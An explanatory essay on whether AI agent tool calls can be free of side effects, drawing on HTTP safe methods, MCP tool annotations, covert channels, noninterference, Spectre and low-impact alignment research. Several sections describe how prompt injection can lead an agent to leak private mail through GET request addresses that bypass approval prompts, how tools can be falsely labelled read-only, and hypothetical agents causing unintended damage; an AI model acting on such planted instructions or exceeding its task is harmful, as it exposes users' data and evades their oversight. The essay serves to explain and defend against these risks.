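# Can Any AI Agent Action Be Classified as Side-Effect Free?

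## What "read-only" and "side effect" mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by sending requests to other programs and reading what comes back. Each request, together with its arguments, is a tool call, such as searching a mailbox for an invoice, opening a file, fetching a web page, or deleting a record. Many agent systems divide tool calls into reads and writes, and ask a person before a write but not before a read. People usually call the reads "read-only", and often use the term as if it meant "free of side effects". Whether the two phrases describe the same calls depends on what counts as an effect and who can notice one.

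### Why some calls run unasked

The approval prompt is the simplest safety device an agent has. The program that runs the agent (the client) pauses, shows the user what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or a no. *Tools* (2026), a page in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering tools to AI agents, says there should always be a person who can refuse a tool call. It also says clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", which is the unauthorised sending of private data to an outside party. Both rules are recommendations, and the page lets software makers design the interaction however they like.

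Few people want to approve every call an agent makes. An agent may open dozens of files to answer one question about a large program, and a user who has clicked "yes" forty times has probably stopped reading the prompts. In a March 2026 post on tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol observed that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment). So there is steady demand for calls that need no approval, and reads are the obvious candidates.

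Approval prompts also protect against attackers, not just the agent's own mistakes. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar event, to steer what it does. Language models follow instructions they find in text, and they cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. An agent that has read a hostile page may therefore make calls its user never wanted. If those calls belong to the class that runs without approval, an attacker can have the agent do anything that class permits without a human checking it first.

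### What one page fetch leaves behind

A user whose agent can read her mailbox and calendar asks it whether a certain clinic opens on Saturdays. The agent calls a fetch tool, which requests a page from the clinic's website and returns the text. Neither the page nor any file on her computer has changed, so almost everyone would call this a read. More exactly, it is an external read, because the request goes to an outside party. Opening a file on her own disk would be a local read, which sends nothing to anyone else.

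Even so, the fetch leaves a fair amount behind, starting with the clinic's access log. Most web servers log every request they answer. *RFC 9110*, the current Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and agents use to request pages, warns that these logs can identify a person's reading patterns and subjects of interest. At a clinic, that may reveal something about their health. *RFC 9110* adds that removing names from individual entries usually isn't enough, because the pattern of access can still identify the person.

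The log line normally includes the address of the page, and an address can carry data. Many addresses end in a query string, the part after a question mark, which passes values to the server, such as "day=saturday". The clinic's server needs that value to look up the right hours. But whoever composes the address chooses the text in the query string. If the agent put a sentence from the user's mailbox there, the clinic's server would receive the sentence and probably store it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls this kind of attack URL-based data exfiltration, and likewise explains that requesting a page sends its address to the site and that sites commonly log the addresses they receive.

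A web address can hold a lot of text. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) notes that the HTTP standard recommends support for addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is space for roughly a thousand English words. The IETF standard describes addresses as "intended to be shared, not secured". They appear in bookmarks, on screens and in the logs of intermediate machines, and a browser may send the address of one page to the next site it visits.

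The rest of the request also reveals something about the sender. Header fields (lines of description that accompany a request) may name the client's software and preferred languages. Together, these details can be distinctive enough for a site to recognise the same client later, which is called fingerprinting. Language preferences alone may suggest that the user belongs to a particular ethnic group. If another company runs the fetch tool, that company also sees the call. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, every request has included the client's identity and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

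The clinic's server can also record when the request arrived, so its operator learns that somebody was looking into Saturday hours at 9.14 on a Tuesday. One timestamp is nearly worthless, but the timing of a series of fetches can carry information even when every address in the series is innocuous. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a route that carries information through something nobody meant for communication.

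Fetching a page can also affect caches, which keep copies of responses so that they can answer identical requests faster. HTTP lets caches store ordinary page fetches unless a header forbids it. After the agent's fetch, a machine between the user and the clinic may hold a copy of the page, and the next person to ask for it may get it sooner. The user's own cache can also let a site track her. The site can attach a unique tag to a page that the client stores, then recognise the client by reading the tag back on a later visit. The HTTP standard lists this among the protocol's privacy risks.

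Fetching data uses resources. MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, so each call may use up part of an allowance, and some services charge per request. A request can also cost someone else money. In the IETF document's example, when a person selects an advertisement on a web page, the request often charges an advertiser's account.

Finally, the fetch changes the agent. The page's text enters the model's context, the text it works from, and may influence every later step. Any instructions planted in the page enter the same way. Engineers can't remove this effect, because the agent reads the page to get its text into the context.

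A local read avoids most of these effects. No outside server receives an address, no intermediate machine stores a copy, and no one else's log gains an entry. The text still enters the agent's context, and many file systems can record when a file was last opened.

### Side effects for programmers, security researchers and alignment researchers

Fields differ on which of these consequences count as side effects. In programming, a function has a side effect if it changes some state besides returning its result. By a strict reading, the line in the clinic's log is a side effect. In practice, programmers tend to ignore logs and timing and look at the state that matters to the application. Here that state is the clinic's opening hours, which the fetch doesn't change, so in this sense the call has no side effect.

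Security researchers ask what an observer could learn from an action. An observer is any party or system that could notice a difference the action made, such as the clinic's administrator, the company that runs the fetch tool, or another customer behind the same cache. What an observer could learn has little to do with whether the action changed state. A request can disclose a diagnosis without changing any of the clinic's records, while an agent that rewrites a file on a private disk changes state but reveals nothing to outsiders.

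In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a side effect is a change in what is possible afterwards. Researchers measure it against a baseline, such as what would have happened without the action. Suppose the fetch uses the last request in the user's daily quota, so she can't look anything else up until tomorrow. That counts as a side effect, even though the fetch didn't change the clinic's page or leak a secret. An extra line in a server log barely counts.

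To cover all of this, a side effect can be defined as any change or disclosure an action causes beyond the result it returns. Under this broad definition, almost no action is free of side effects unless we specify the observer. The clinic fetch has no side effect for the next visitor who reads the opening hours, but it has several for the clinic's administrator.

### "Safe" methods in HTTP

The designers of the web ran into the same problem in the 1990s. Every HTTP request has a method that specifies the kind of request. GET is for fetching a page, POST is for sending the server data to process, and DELETE is for removing something. Brocklehurst (2015), in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, recalls that users of the early web could see the difference on the screen. Clicking a link sent a GET and meant the user wanted to see a document. Pressing a form's button usually sent a POST,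 which might send an email or make a permanent change somewhere.

Section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110 defines a method as "safe" if its defined semantics are "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the origin server (the server responsible for the page). Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on that server. The section lists GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe.

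The standard's definition of "safe" allows a server to respond to a safe request by doing things that are potentially harmful, are not entirely read-only, or cause side effects. The request still counts as safe because the client "did not request that additional behavior" and so can't be held accountable for it. For example, appending to an access log is considered safe even though the log might fill the disk and bring the server down.

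"Safe" therefore defines who is responsible for any effect, but doesn't guarantee that there won't be one. The people who maintain HTTP have read it this way too. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Rose (2017) noted that the client alone has to make the judgement, presumably because it can't know what the server is doing.

The idea of a safe method is nearly as old as the web. RFC 2068, the HTTP/1.1 standard of January 1997, says that by convention GET and HEAD "should never have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval" (Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, *9.1.1 Safe Methods*). It concedes that nobody can ensure a server produces no side effects in response to a GET, and adds that some dynamic pages treat such effects as a feature. Users are not accountable for these effects because they did not request them. After a 1999 revision came RFC 7231, whose definition Brocklehurst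 quotes in full. RFC 9110 replaced RFC 7231 and eight other documents in June 2022 (RFC Editor, 2022), but kept the definition almost word for word. One small change is in the example of an overfull log, which is now said to cause the server to fail rather than "crash the server".

One change since 1997 does matter for agents. The party who did not request the side effects was the *user* in the old text and is the *client* in the current text. The two are nearly interchangeable for a browser, which mostly requests what its user clicks on. But an agent may request something its user didn't ask for. The user asked about Saturday hours, the model composed the address, and a stranger may have used planted text to tell the model what to put in it. The definition doesn't settle which of them "requested" the result, and nobody wrote it with that case in mind.

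A second difficulty is that the request itself can contain private data. Under the rule on accountability, the client isn't responsible for whatever the *server* adds, but if the query string contains a sentence from the user's mailbox, the client sent it. The request's method is still safe, because the client hasn't asked to change anything on the clinic's website. Leaking private mail is arguably not "reasonable use", and the definition rules out harm only for reasonable use. But a program that decides whether to show a prompt can't tell from the word GET whether a use is reasonable.

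Section 17.9 of the HTTP standard calls it unwise to put sensitive information in an address. It notes that developers often prefer POST for such data because POST carries it in the body of the request, although this means using an unsafe method for what would otherwise be a safe request. An approval system that asks for permission before every POST but allows every GET therefore interrupts the more private way of sending a query and lets through the one more likely to expose data.

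The IETF closed part of this gap in June 2026 with a new method, QUERY, which carries its question in the body as POST does but counts as safe. Reschke and colleagues give logging as one reason for the method, since addresses are more likely than bodies to be logged. This helps keep the question from third parties who read logs, but the receiving server still gets all of it. QUERY is safe only "with regard to the target resource", and the server may create additional resources while it answers, such as a temporary results page. A request can therefore carry far more private text than an address would hold, and create a new page on the server, and still be safe in the standard's sense.

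The HTTP definition is still a good one for its purpose, which is to let search-engine crawlers, and browsers that load pages ahead of time, work without breaking things. It depends on site owners' cooperation. If an address contains an instruction such as "do=delete", the owner must disable the instruction for safe requests, or the next crawler to follow every link will start deleting. The HTTP specification also gives hostile text as one reason for the distinction, which lets clients restrict the automated use of *unsafe* methods when they process untrusted content. Restricting only those methods is sensible for a browser, which doesn't write its user's mail into addresses because a page contains instructions to do so. An agent might, and it would need only GET, which counts as safe.

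### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own version of the distinction in its annotations, which are labels that a tool's provider attaches to the tool. The specification has included them since March 2025. Its schema defines four annotations that describe behaviour, each either true or false.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Always |
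| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true | Only if readOnlyHint is false |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | false | Only if readOnlyHint is false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities | true | Always |

A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as able to write, make destructive changes and reach the outside world. Many tools have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

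Marking a tool as read-only makes two of the other hints meaningless, because they describe changes and a read-only tool makes none. It doesn't affect openWorldHint, since a tool can interact with outside systems without changing anything. The schema's example of an open-world tool is web search, which is an ordinary read, and its example of a closed one is a memory tool. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a guide for programmers who build MCP tools, includes a code sample in which a tool that fetches stock prices from an outside service is labeled both read-only and open-world. The tool that fetched the clinic's page would have both labels too.

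Both fields are also somewhat open to interpretation. The one-line definition of readOnlyHint doesn't specify what a tool's "environment" includes, so it is unclear whether the clinic's access log is part of it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

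What happens to the user's data depends on how a client combines the two hints. In the maintainers' examples, a client can skip the confirmation dialog if readOnlyHint is true, and should scrutinise the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary if openWorldHint is true. A client that applied this advice to the clinic fetch in the obvious order would send the request without asking, then inspect the page that comes back. That is a reasonable way to catch planted instructions, but it doesn't protect any data in the query string, which the client has already sent.

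A client could ask for approval before every open-world call, but then every web search would trigger a prompt and only local reads would run without one. The maintainers mention a compromise, which is to block open-world tools only in sessions that have already touched private data. The reasoning comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security. His "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating externally. A page fetcher provides the last two, since it brings in strangers' text and sends out addresses. Access to the user's mailbox provides the first. No annotation on a single tool can express this danger, because it depends on what else the agent can use.

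A tool's provider writes its labels, and a provider can lie. For example, a server can mark a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the review of the original proposal. He wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client makes use of a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the tool's display title.

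The compromise was to make every annotation officially a hint, with no guarantee that it describes the tool accurately. Clients must consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and under the schema they should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinction. This weakens the rule considerably, because a server whose tools the agent can call has usually been installed by someone.

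Spahr-Summers's question has a partial answer, because some false hints do more harm than others. If a provider wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user sees a needless warning, but if the provider wrongly marks it as read-only, the user sees no warning. The maintainers accept this point for untrusted servers, where they say readOnlyHint gives a client nothing to act on. But readOnlyHint also has the most obvious practical use, and they say annotations are most often used today to decide when to show a confirmation prompt.

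Trusting the provider guards against lies, but the clinic example involves none. An honest provider can mark its fetch tool read-only, be right by the schema's definition, and still run a tool that will send a line of private mail to a stranger's server. People who work on the standard know its vocabulary is limited. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing six proposals to change the annotations. Some of the proposals under consideration in March 2026 would mark secrets or unsafe output, and GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in production. OpenAI already checks outgoing data in its own products. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* outlines a mechanism that asks the user or blocks the request when it detects that information from the conversation would reach a third party. The maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee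 against exfiltration to rely on network controls or a sandbox rather than the hints.

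## What security theory can prove about hidden effects

In the early 1970s, security researchers began to study what a program can reveal without openly sending anything. Their work is relevant to read-only calls because it shows what someone can prove about an action's hidden effects and what the proof must assume about the observer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson posed the problem of confining a program in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on his own private data, perhaps to calculate his tax. He can stop the service from opening files he hasn't handed over, but it needs his income figures to do the job, and it may pass them to its owner. Wrong answers would be evidence of a faulty calculation, but the customer will usually have no sign of a leak. Confining the service means running it so that it can't send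 information to any program except the one that called it.

Lampson listed ways a service can leak data to its owner, starting with the obvious ones. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to the owner's program. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can also vary its load on the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect through changes in performance.

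One item on the list requires only read access. Some systems lock a file while a program has it open, so that nobody can write to it while someone else is reading it. A service that can only read one of its owner's files can hold the file open or release it, and the owner can find out which by trying to open it. This passes one bit, and repeating it passes more. The service never changes the contents of any file, so limiting it to read access won't stop the leak.

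Lampson sorted the routes into three groups:

- Storage channels use something the operating system keeps, which the service can change and an outsider can read. The file lock belongs here.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

The clinic fetch can use all three kinds of channel. The address is a legitimate channel, a copy left in a shared cache is a storage channel, and the timing of the request is a covert channel. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too and contrast them with timing channels. Shmatikov writes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that timing channels carry information by "when something happens (rather than what)".

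Debugging won't remove most of these routes. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly. The lock, for example, prevents readers from seeing half-written files.

Lampson then looked for rules that would make confinement hold. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it also makes no calls to other programs, it can't leak data. Lampson called this ban on calls total isolation and judged it impractical, because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. A looser rule lets a confined program call other programs if each is either confined too or trusted by the customer. Whoever writes the trusted operating system then has to find and block every route through which data could leak.

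Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices. The operating system would make the service's load on the machine match a figure the customer had specified, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding needless disk reads. Lampson thought this was simple in concept but might take a lot of resources to enforce. Limiting how much the covert channels could carry would take fewer, if the customer could tolerate some leakage.

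Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he addressed timing by proposing to give each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity. He concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. It was also unclear whether the virtual clock could work, because users can look at a real clock.

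Blocking routes one at a time also works only if every route is known. Lampson believed that an operating system had a finite number of them, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that his list was complete.

### Noninterference

Nine years later, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at the research institute SRI International, found a definition that needs no list of routes. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts from what each user can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

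To make this exact, they described a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a set of states, one of which is the starting state. Two functions define its behaviour:

- do(*s*, *u*, *c*) is the state that follows when user *u* gives command *c* in state *s*.
- out(*s*, *u*) is what user *u* sees in state *s*.

A history *w* is any finite sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Let see(*u*, *w*) stand for what user *u* sees after the machine has run through *w* from its starting state. Let purge(*w*, *G*) stand for the same history with every command from group *G* deleted. Then group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if, for every history *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

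see(*u*, *w*) = see(*u*, purge(*w*, *G*)).

The equation compares what happens when the members of *G* use the machine with what would have happened if they had never touched it. If nobody in *H* can ever tell which of the two took place, nobody in *H* has learned anything about *G* from the machine. The equation has to hold for all histories, including ones the machine's designer would never think of. The file-lock leak violates the equation, even though the equation has no term for locks, because the owner sees an attempt to open the file fail, and it would not have failed if the service had done nothing.

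The definition depends on the function `out`. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that `out` contains all the information the system gives to users. They added that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, another set of lecture slides, lists this assumption as implicit in the model. So if `out` omits response times, a proof of noninterference doesn't cover them.

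Nobody can check infinitely many histories one by one. A later result by Goguen and Meseguer, the unwinding theorem, replaces them with conditions on single actions. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a clear version. First sort the machine's states into classes, so that all the states in a class look alike to a given observer. Then check three things:

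1. When the observer acts, states that look alike give the same output.
2. Any single action, performed in two states that look alike, leads to two states that still look alike.
3. An action by someone who must not interfere with the observer always leaves the machine in a state that looks the same as before.

If all three hold, the observer can't distinguish any history from its purged version. The proof uses induction on the length of the history to show that the two runs still look alike after each added action. An engineer can therefore check each command once and get a guarantee about every sequence of commands.

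Noninterference in this plain form often forbids too much, because useful systems have to let some information through. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages for a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, but the header has to bypass it because the network's switches need to read the header. The plaintext side of the device therefore affects the network side, but it must do so only through the encryption unit and the bypass. For such policies, Rushby adopted a definition of interference developed earlier by Haigh and Young and added a new unwinding theorem. Since earlier attempts at the problem had failed, he had a machine check the proof. Fetching a page resembles the encryption device, since the request has to reach the site. Information-flow policies for agents also specify which data may take which route.

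### A read that passes and then fails

Suppose Ann and Ben share a library with two records. Record *x* holds 7 and record *y* holds 4. The only command is "read", so nobody can change either number. The first time anyone reads a record, the library takes 10 milliseconds to fetch it from disk and keeps a copy in an initially empty cache. Later reads of that record come from the cache and take 1 millisecond. Does Ann interfere with Ben?

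Suppose first that Ben sees only the values his own reads return. He always gets 7 when he reads *x* and 4 when he reads *y*. Deleting Ann's reads from the history can't change that, because no read changes a stored number. The equation holds for every history, so Ann does not interfere with Ben.

Now let Ben see the response time as well, and take the history in which Ann reads *x* once before Ben does.

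| What happened before Ben reads *x* | Value Ben gets | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Ann read *x* | 7 | 1 ms |
| Nothing (Ann's read deleted) | 7 | 10 ms |

Ben sees something different in the two rows, and this one counterexample is enough to show that Ann interferes with Ben. If *x* is a page about a rare illness and only Ann and Ben use the library, Ben now knows that Ann has been reading about it. Researchers have measured timing differences of this kind in live AI services.

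While Ben sees only values, all the states of the cache look alike to him, so Ann's read meets Rushby's third condition. Once he sees times, he can tell an empty cache from one that holds *x*. Her read then fails the condition because it takes the machine from one state to the other. Only what Ben could observe changed between the two tests, while the library, the command and the stored data stayed the same.

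The library's owner could give Ann and Ben separate caches, so that Ben's response times depend only on his own reads. Another repair is to hold back every answer until 10 milliseconds have passed. Either repair makes the equation hold again in this model, times included. Separate caches use more memory, though, and the delay removes the cache's speed advantage. On a real machine, Ben might also have to wait for the disk while the library serves Ann. The model leaves out queues, so a proof about it would not cover that wait.

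### How much a channel can carry

Noninterference either holds or fails. Lampson's less demanding option, limiting a leak, requires a way to measure the leak's size, which information theory already had. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measures information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives.

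A sender who chooses one of eight permitted outcomes can convey at most three bits to a receiver who sees the choice. They can agree beforehand to number the outcomes in binary, from 000 to 111, so that each outcome stands for three binary digits (log₂ 8 = 3). Warren Weaver does the same calculation for sixteen messages in his introduction to Shannon's theory and gets four bits.

Three bits is the maximum, and the average may well be lower. If one outcome occurs half the time and the other seven share the remaining half equally, the receiver learns about 2.4 bits per choice on average. The channel's capacity is the highest average the sender can achieve by varying how often each outcome occurs.

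The same reasoning applies to a program that takes in a secret and produces an output. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that such a program's capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. The output can't reveal more information about the secret than the observer's prior uncertainty about the output. That uncertainty is greatest when all outputs are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Counting the possible outputs is therefore enough to measure the worst possible leak. A program with only one possible output has a capacity of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, which agrees with noninterference, since an output that never changes can't depend on the secret.

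The count has to include everything the receiver can distinguish. If each of the eight outcomes can arrive early or late, and the receiver can tell which, there are sixteen possibilities and the ceiling rises to four bits. The ceiling also applies to only one choice. Ten choices in a row, with eight outcomes each, allow 8¹⁰ sequences, or 30 bits.

How quickly the total grows therefore matters for systems that keep interacting. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) proves that in one class of these systems, the information grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only as its logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of a thousand is about ten. The paper treats linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe, and it provides an efficient algorithm for determining which kind a given system has.

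Even a very faint signal can leak information. Lampson pointed out that a service's effect on the machine's performance creates a noisy channel, and that with a suitable code the service can reliably send a message through it as long as the effect isn't zero. A smaller effect lowers the transmission rate, perhaps to a very slow one.

### Why no checker can decide every program

All of this assumes that someone knows what a program does. But no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file, for example.

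Given any program that only computes and contains no command for deleting files, we can add a last line that deletes one. The extended program deletes the file if and only if the original program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program will delete a file could therefore also tell whether the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so this checker can't exist. The same argument applies to sending a request or writing to a log.

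Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text is written, and some programs have it while others don't. To apply the theorem to effects, we count them as part of what a program computes.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives an answer for every program and is never wrong. It is still easy to see that a program that adds two numbers and stops will not delete a file. A checker that relaxes one of the requirements can also be useful, for example one that sometimes raises a false alarm.

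Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that most interesting properties of programs are undecidable and looked for informative ones that a compiler can still determine before the program runs. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) presented this approach, called an effect system, to a wider audience in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*. Many programming languages give each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", which describes the value it returns. Lucassen and Gifford also gave each expression an effect, which describes what evaluating it may do to memory. An effect consists of an operation (allocating, reading or writing) and a region, which is a named part of memory. An expression with no effects is called pure.

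The compiler works out the effect of a large expression from the effects of its parts. In a conditional such as "if A then B else C", it generally can't determine in advance whether A will be true, so Lucassen assigned the conditional the combined effects of all three parts. Suppose a program writes to a region only if some whole number is both odd and even. It will never write anything, but the compiler still records a possible write. A policy that admits only pure programs would reject this one, even though it is harmless.

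The system raises false alarms, but it never misses an effect of the kind it tracks. Lucassen proved that a program that passes the check allocates, reads and writes memory only in the regions its effect description lists. MCP's readOnlyHint is the provider's own claim, whereas a compiler derives effects from the code. An agent's client usually can't do the same for a tool that runs on someone else's server, because it doesn't have the tool's code. Many later systems that built on this early work used effect descriptions inside the compiler without showing them to programmers, according to *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026). Java's checked exceptions, which list the errors that a piece of code may raise, are the best-known effect descriptions that programmers do see.

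Even in an effect system, an expression is "pure" only with respect to an observer, such as the rest of the program. Lucassen's language allows an expression to set aside a private region of memory. In one of his examples, an expression allocates a location in such a region, writes the value "true" there, reads it back and returns it. The compiler classes the expression as pure, even though it writes to memory, because no other part of the program can reach the region once the expression has finished. Lucassen also found that he had to be more careful when several computations run at once, because the order in which one does two otherwise unrelated things may be visible to another.

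### Spectre

Because programs share hardware, other programs may also be able to observe a computation's effects. A value may take hundreds of clock cycles to arrive from main memory. While they wait, many processors save a copy of their registers (the small stores that hold the values in use), guess which path the program will take and continue along it. This is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores the saved registers and takes the right path. The program's own values are then the same as if the discarded work had never happened.

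*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. While the processor is on the wrong path, it may read from memory, and each read can bring data into the cache. The processor restores its registers afterwards, but not its cache. Which data the cache holds can depend on a secret that the program should never have accessed, and an attacker can recover the secret by timing later reads. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors, whose designs are in billions of devices. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless to security because the processor always restored the program's state.

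A read can change the cache even when the processor throws away the result. Such a read is among the best candidates for an action without side effects, because it leaves nothing behind at the level of the instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, likewise says that rollback erases the effects visible to a programmer, while the state of the data cache persists.

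The underlying difficulty is that an instruction set specifies results but not how long they take to compute. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the example of a program that multiplies a number by a secret. On some processors, this takes the same time for every secret. Others have a shortcut for multiplying by zero, so the running time reveals whether the secret is zero. The same program may therefore leak on one machine and be safe on another. The paper also describes a program that deliberately waits one second for one secret and a hundred for another, which will leak on any reasonable processor.

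A leakage contract fills the gap by stating, for each instruction, what an observer might learn. In one of Reineke's examples, every multiplication may reveal its second operand, and every memory access may reveal its address. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) describes how such a contract divides the proof of noninterference between hardware engineers and programmers, so that neither group needs to know the details of the other's work. The hardware engineers prove that their processor reveals only what the contract lists, and the programmers prove that, for their program, nothing on the list depends on a secret.

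*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the cycle-by-cycle timing of a simple processor design with speculative execution depends only on what the contract lists. It then combines this proof with a check on software to obtain a single theorem about a Salsa20 cipher program running on that processor. Because the theorem covers everything that could affect the timing, it rules out undiscovered timing leaks as well as known ones.

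Lau and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover power consumption, timing differences within a single cycle, or attackers with physical access to the machine. The processor runs one thread and a small set of instructions. They also give an example of a model that doesn't match the hardware. HACL\*, a library of formally verified cryptographic code, assumes that multiplying whole numbers always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and Intel-compatible processors.

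### Does it follow that nothing is side-effect free?

One could argue that no action is free of side effects, because every action takes time and energy that somebody could in principle measure. Kocher and colleagues provide some support for the premise, observing that computations on physical devices often have observable effects beyond their outputs, and that researchers have extracted secrets from power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and even sound.

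The conclusion follows if "free of side effects" means undetectable by anyone, including an observer holding an antenna next to the processor. In that sense it is probably true, but it doesn't help much in designing an approval prompt, because it puts opening a local file in the same class as deleting a database. The argument fails for a particular observer, because an action that someone can notice isn't necessarily noticeable to Ben. A proof of a few lines shows that with separate caches, Ann's reads in the toy library don't affect the values Ben gets or how long he waits, though somebody watching the electricity meter might still notice them.

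Rice's theorem doesn't support the sweeping conclusion either. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove properties of individual programs, or write programs in a language whose compiler proves those properties for them.

Lampson's doubt about ever finding all the channels is more troubling. If he was right, nobody can be sure that a model of a real system includes everything an observer can see, and an action that is provably free of effects in the model may still have them in the world. Spectre was this kind of surprise. An incomplete model is a reason for caution about a proof, but it doesn't establish that there is a leak. Models also improve, and eight years after Spectre, Lau and colleagues had a proof that accounts for speculative execution.

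The theorems can therefore show that an action is free of side effects only for a stated observer and under a stated model of what that observer can see. A label like readOnlyHint specifies neither, so there is nothing definite to prove about it. An agent can't fetch a page without sending a request that the website's operator sees, so no proof could show that the fetch has no side effects for the operator. But it may be possible to prove noninterference for another user who shares no cache or other resource with the agent.

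Noninterference concerns whole histories, so a local read can interfere with an observer even if the read itself sends nothing. In this example, the agent's context is part of the machine's state, and the clinic is the observer. The agent opens a private file, and the clinic sees nothing. Two steps later, the agent fetches a page from the clinic's website, using an address that includes a phrase from the file. Deleting the local read from this history would change the address the clinic receives, so the read has interfered with the clinic by Goguen and Meseguer's definition. The same read would not interfere if the agent had no means of sending anything out.

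## How alignment research measures side effects

Noninterference either holds or fails. An agent that does anything useful will change something, so alignment researchers needed to measure how much it changes and separate small changes from disastrous ones.

### Vases nobody thought to list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot whose designer rewards it only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything that could go wrong. An objective that mentions only one feature of a large environment implicitly gives no value to the others, so the robot may wreck any of them for a tiny gain in reward.

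Side effects are similar across many tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues therefore thought it was worth looking for a general remedy. They expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because a room may already be the way people want it. One of their suggestions was to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, so that it would prefer ways of doing its job that disturb less.

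Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had far more powerful systems in mind. An AI that has to filter spam from an email account could do so by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything it mustn't do, they gave it the objective

*U* = *u* − μ*R*.

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. *u* has an upper limit that isn't hard to approach, but *R* has no upper limit. Otherwise the AI might accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge score.

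Later theory supports the worry behind this research. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for the true objective will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in was specified with an astronomical number of bits. It also proves that a modest specification can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

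### Every action changes something

Penalising an agent for everything its actions affect would not change which actions it chooses. In his page *low impact*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a twitching thumb moves atoms whose gravity eventually has an infinitesimal effect on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If impact is the number of things an action affects, every action has the maximum impact and so receives the same penalty.

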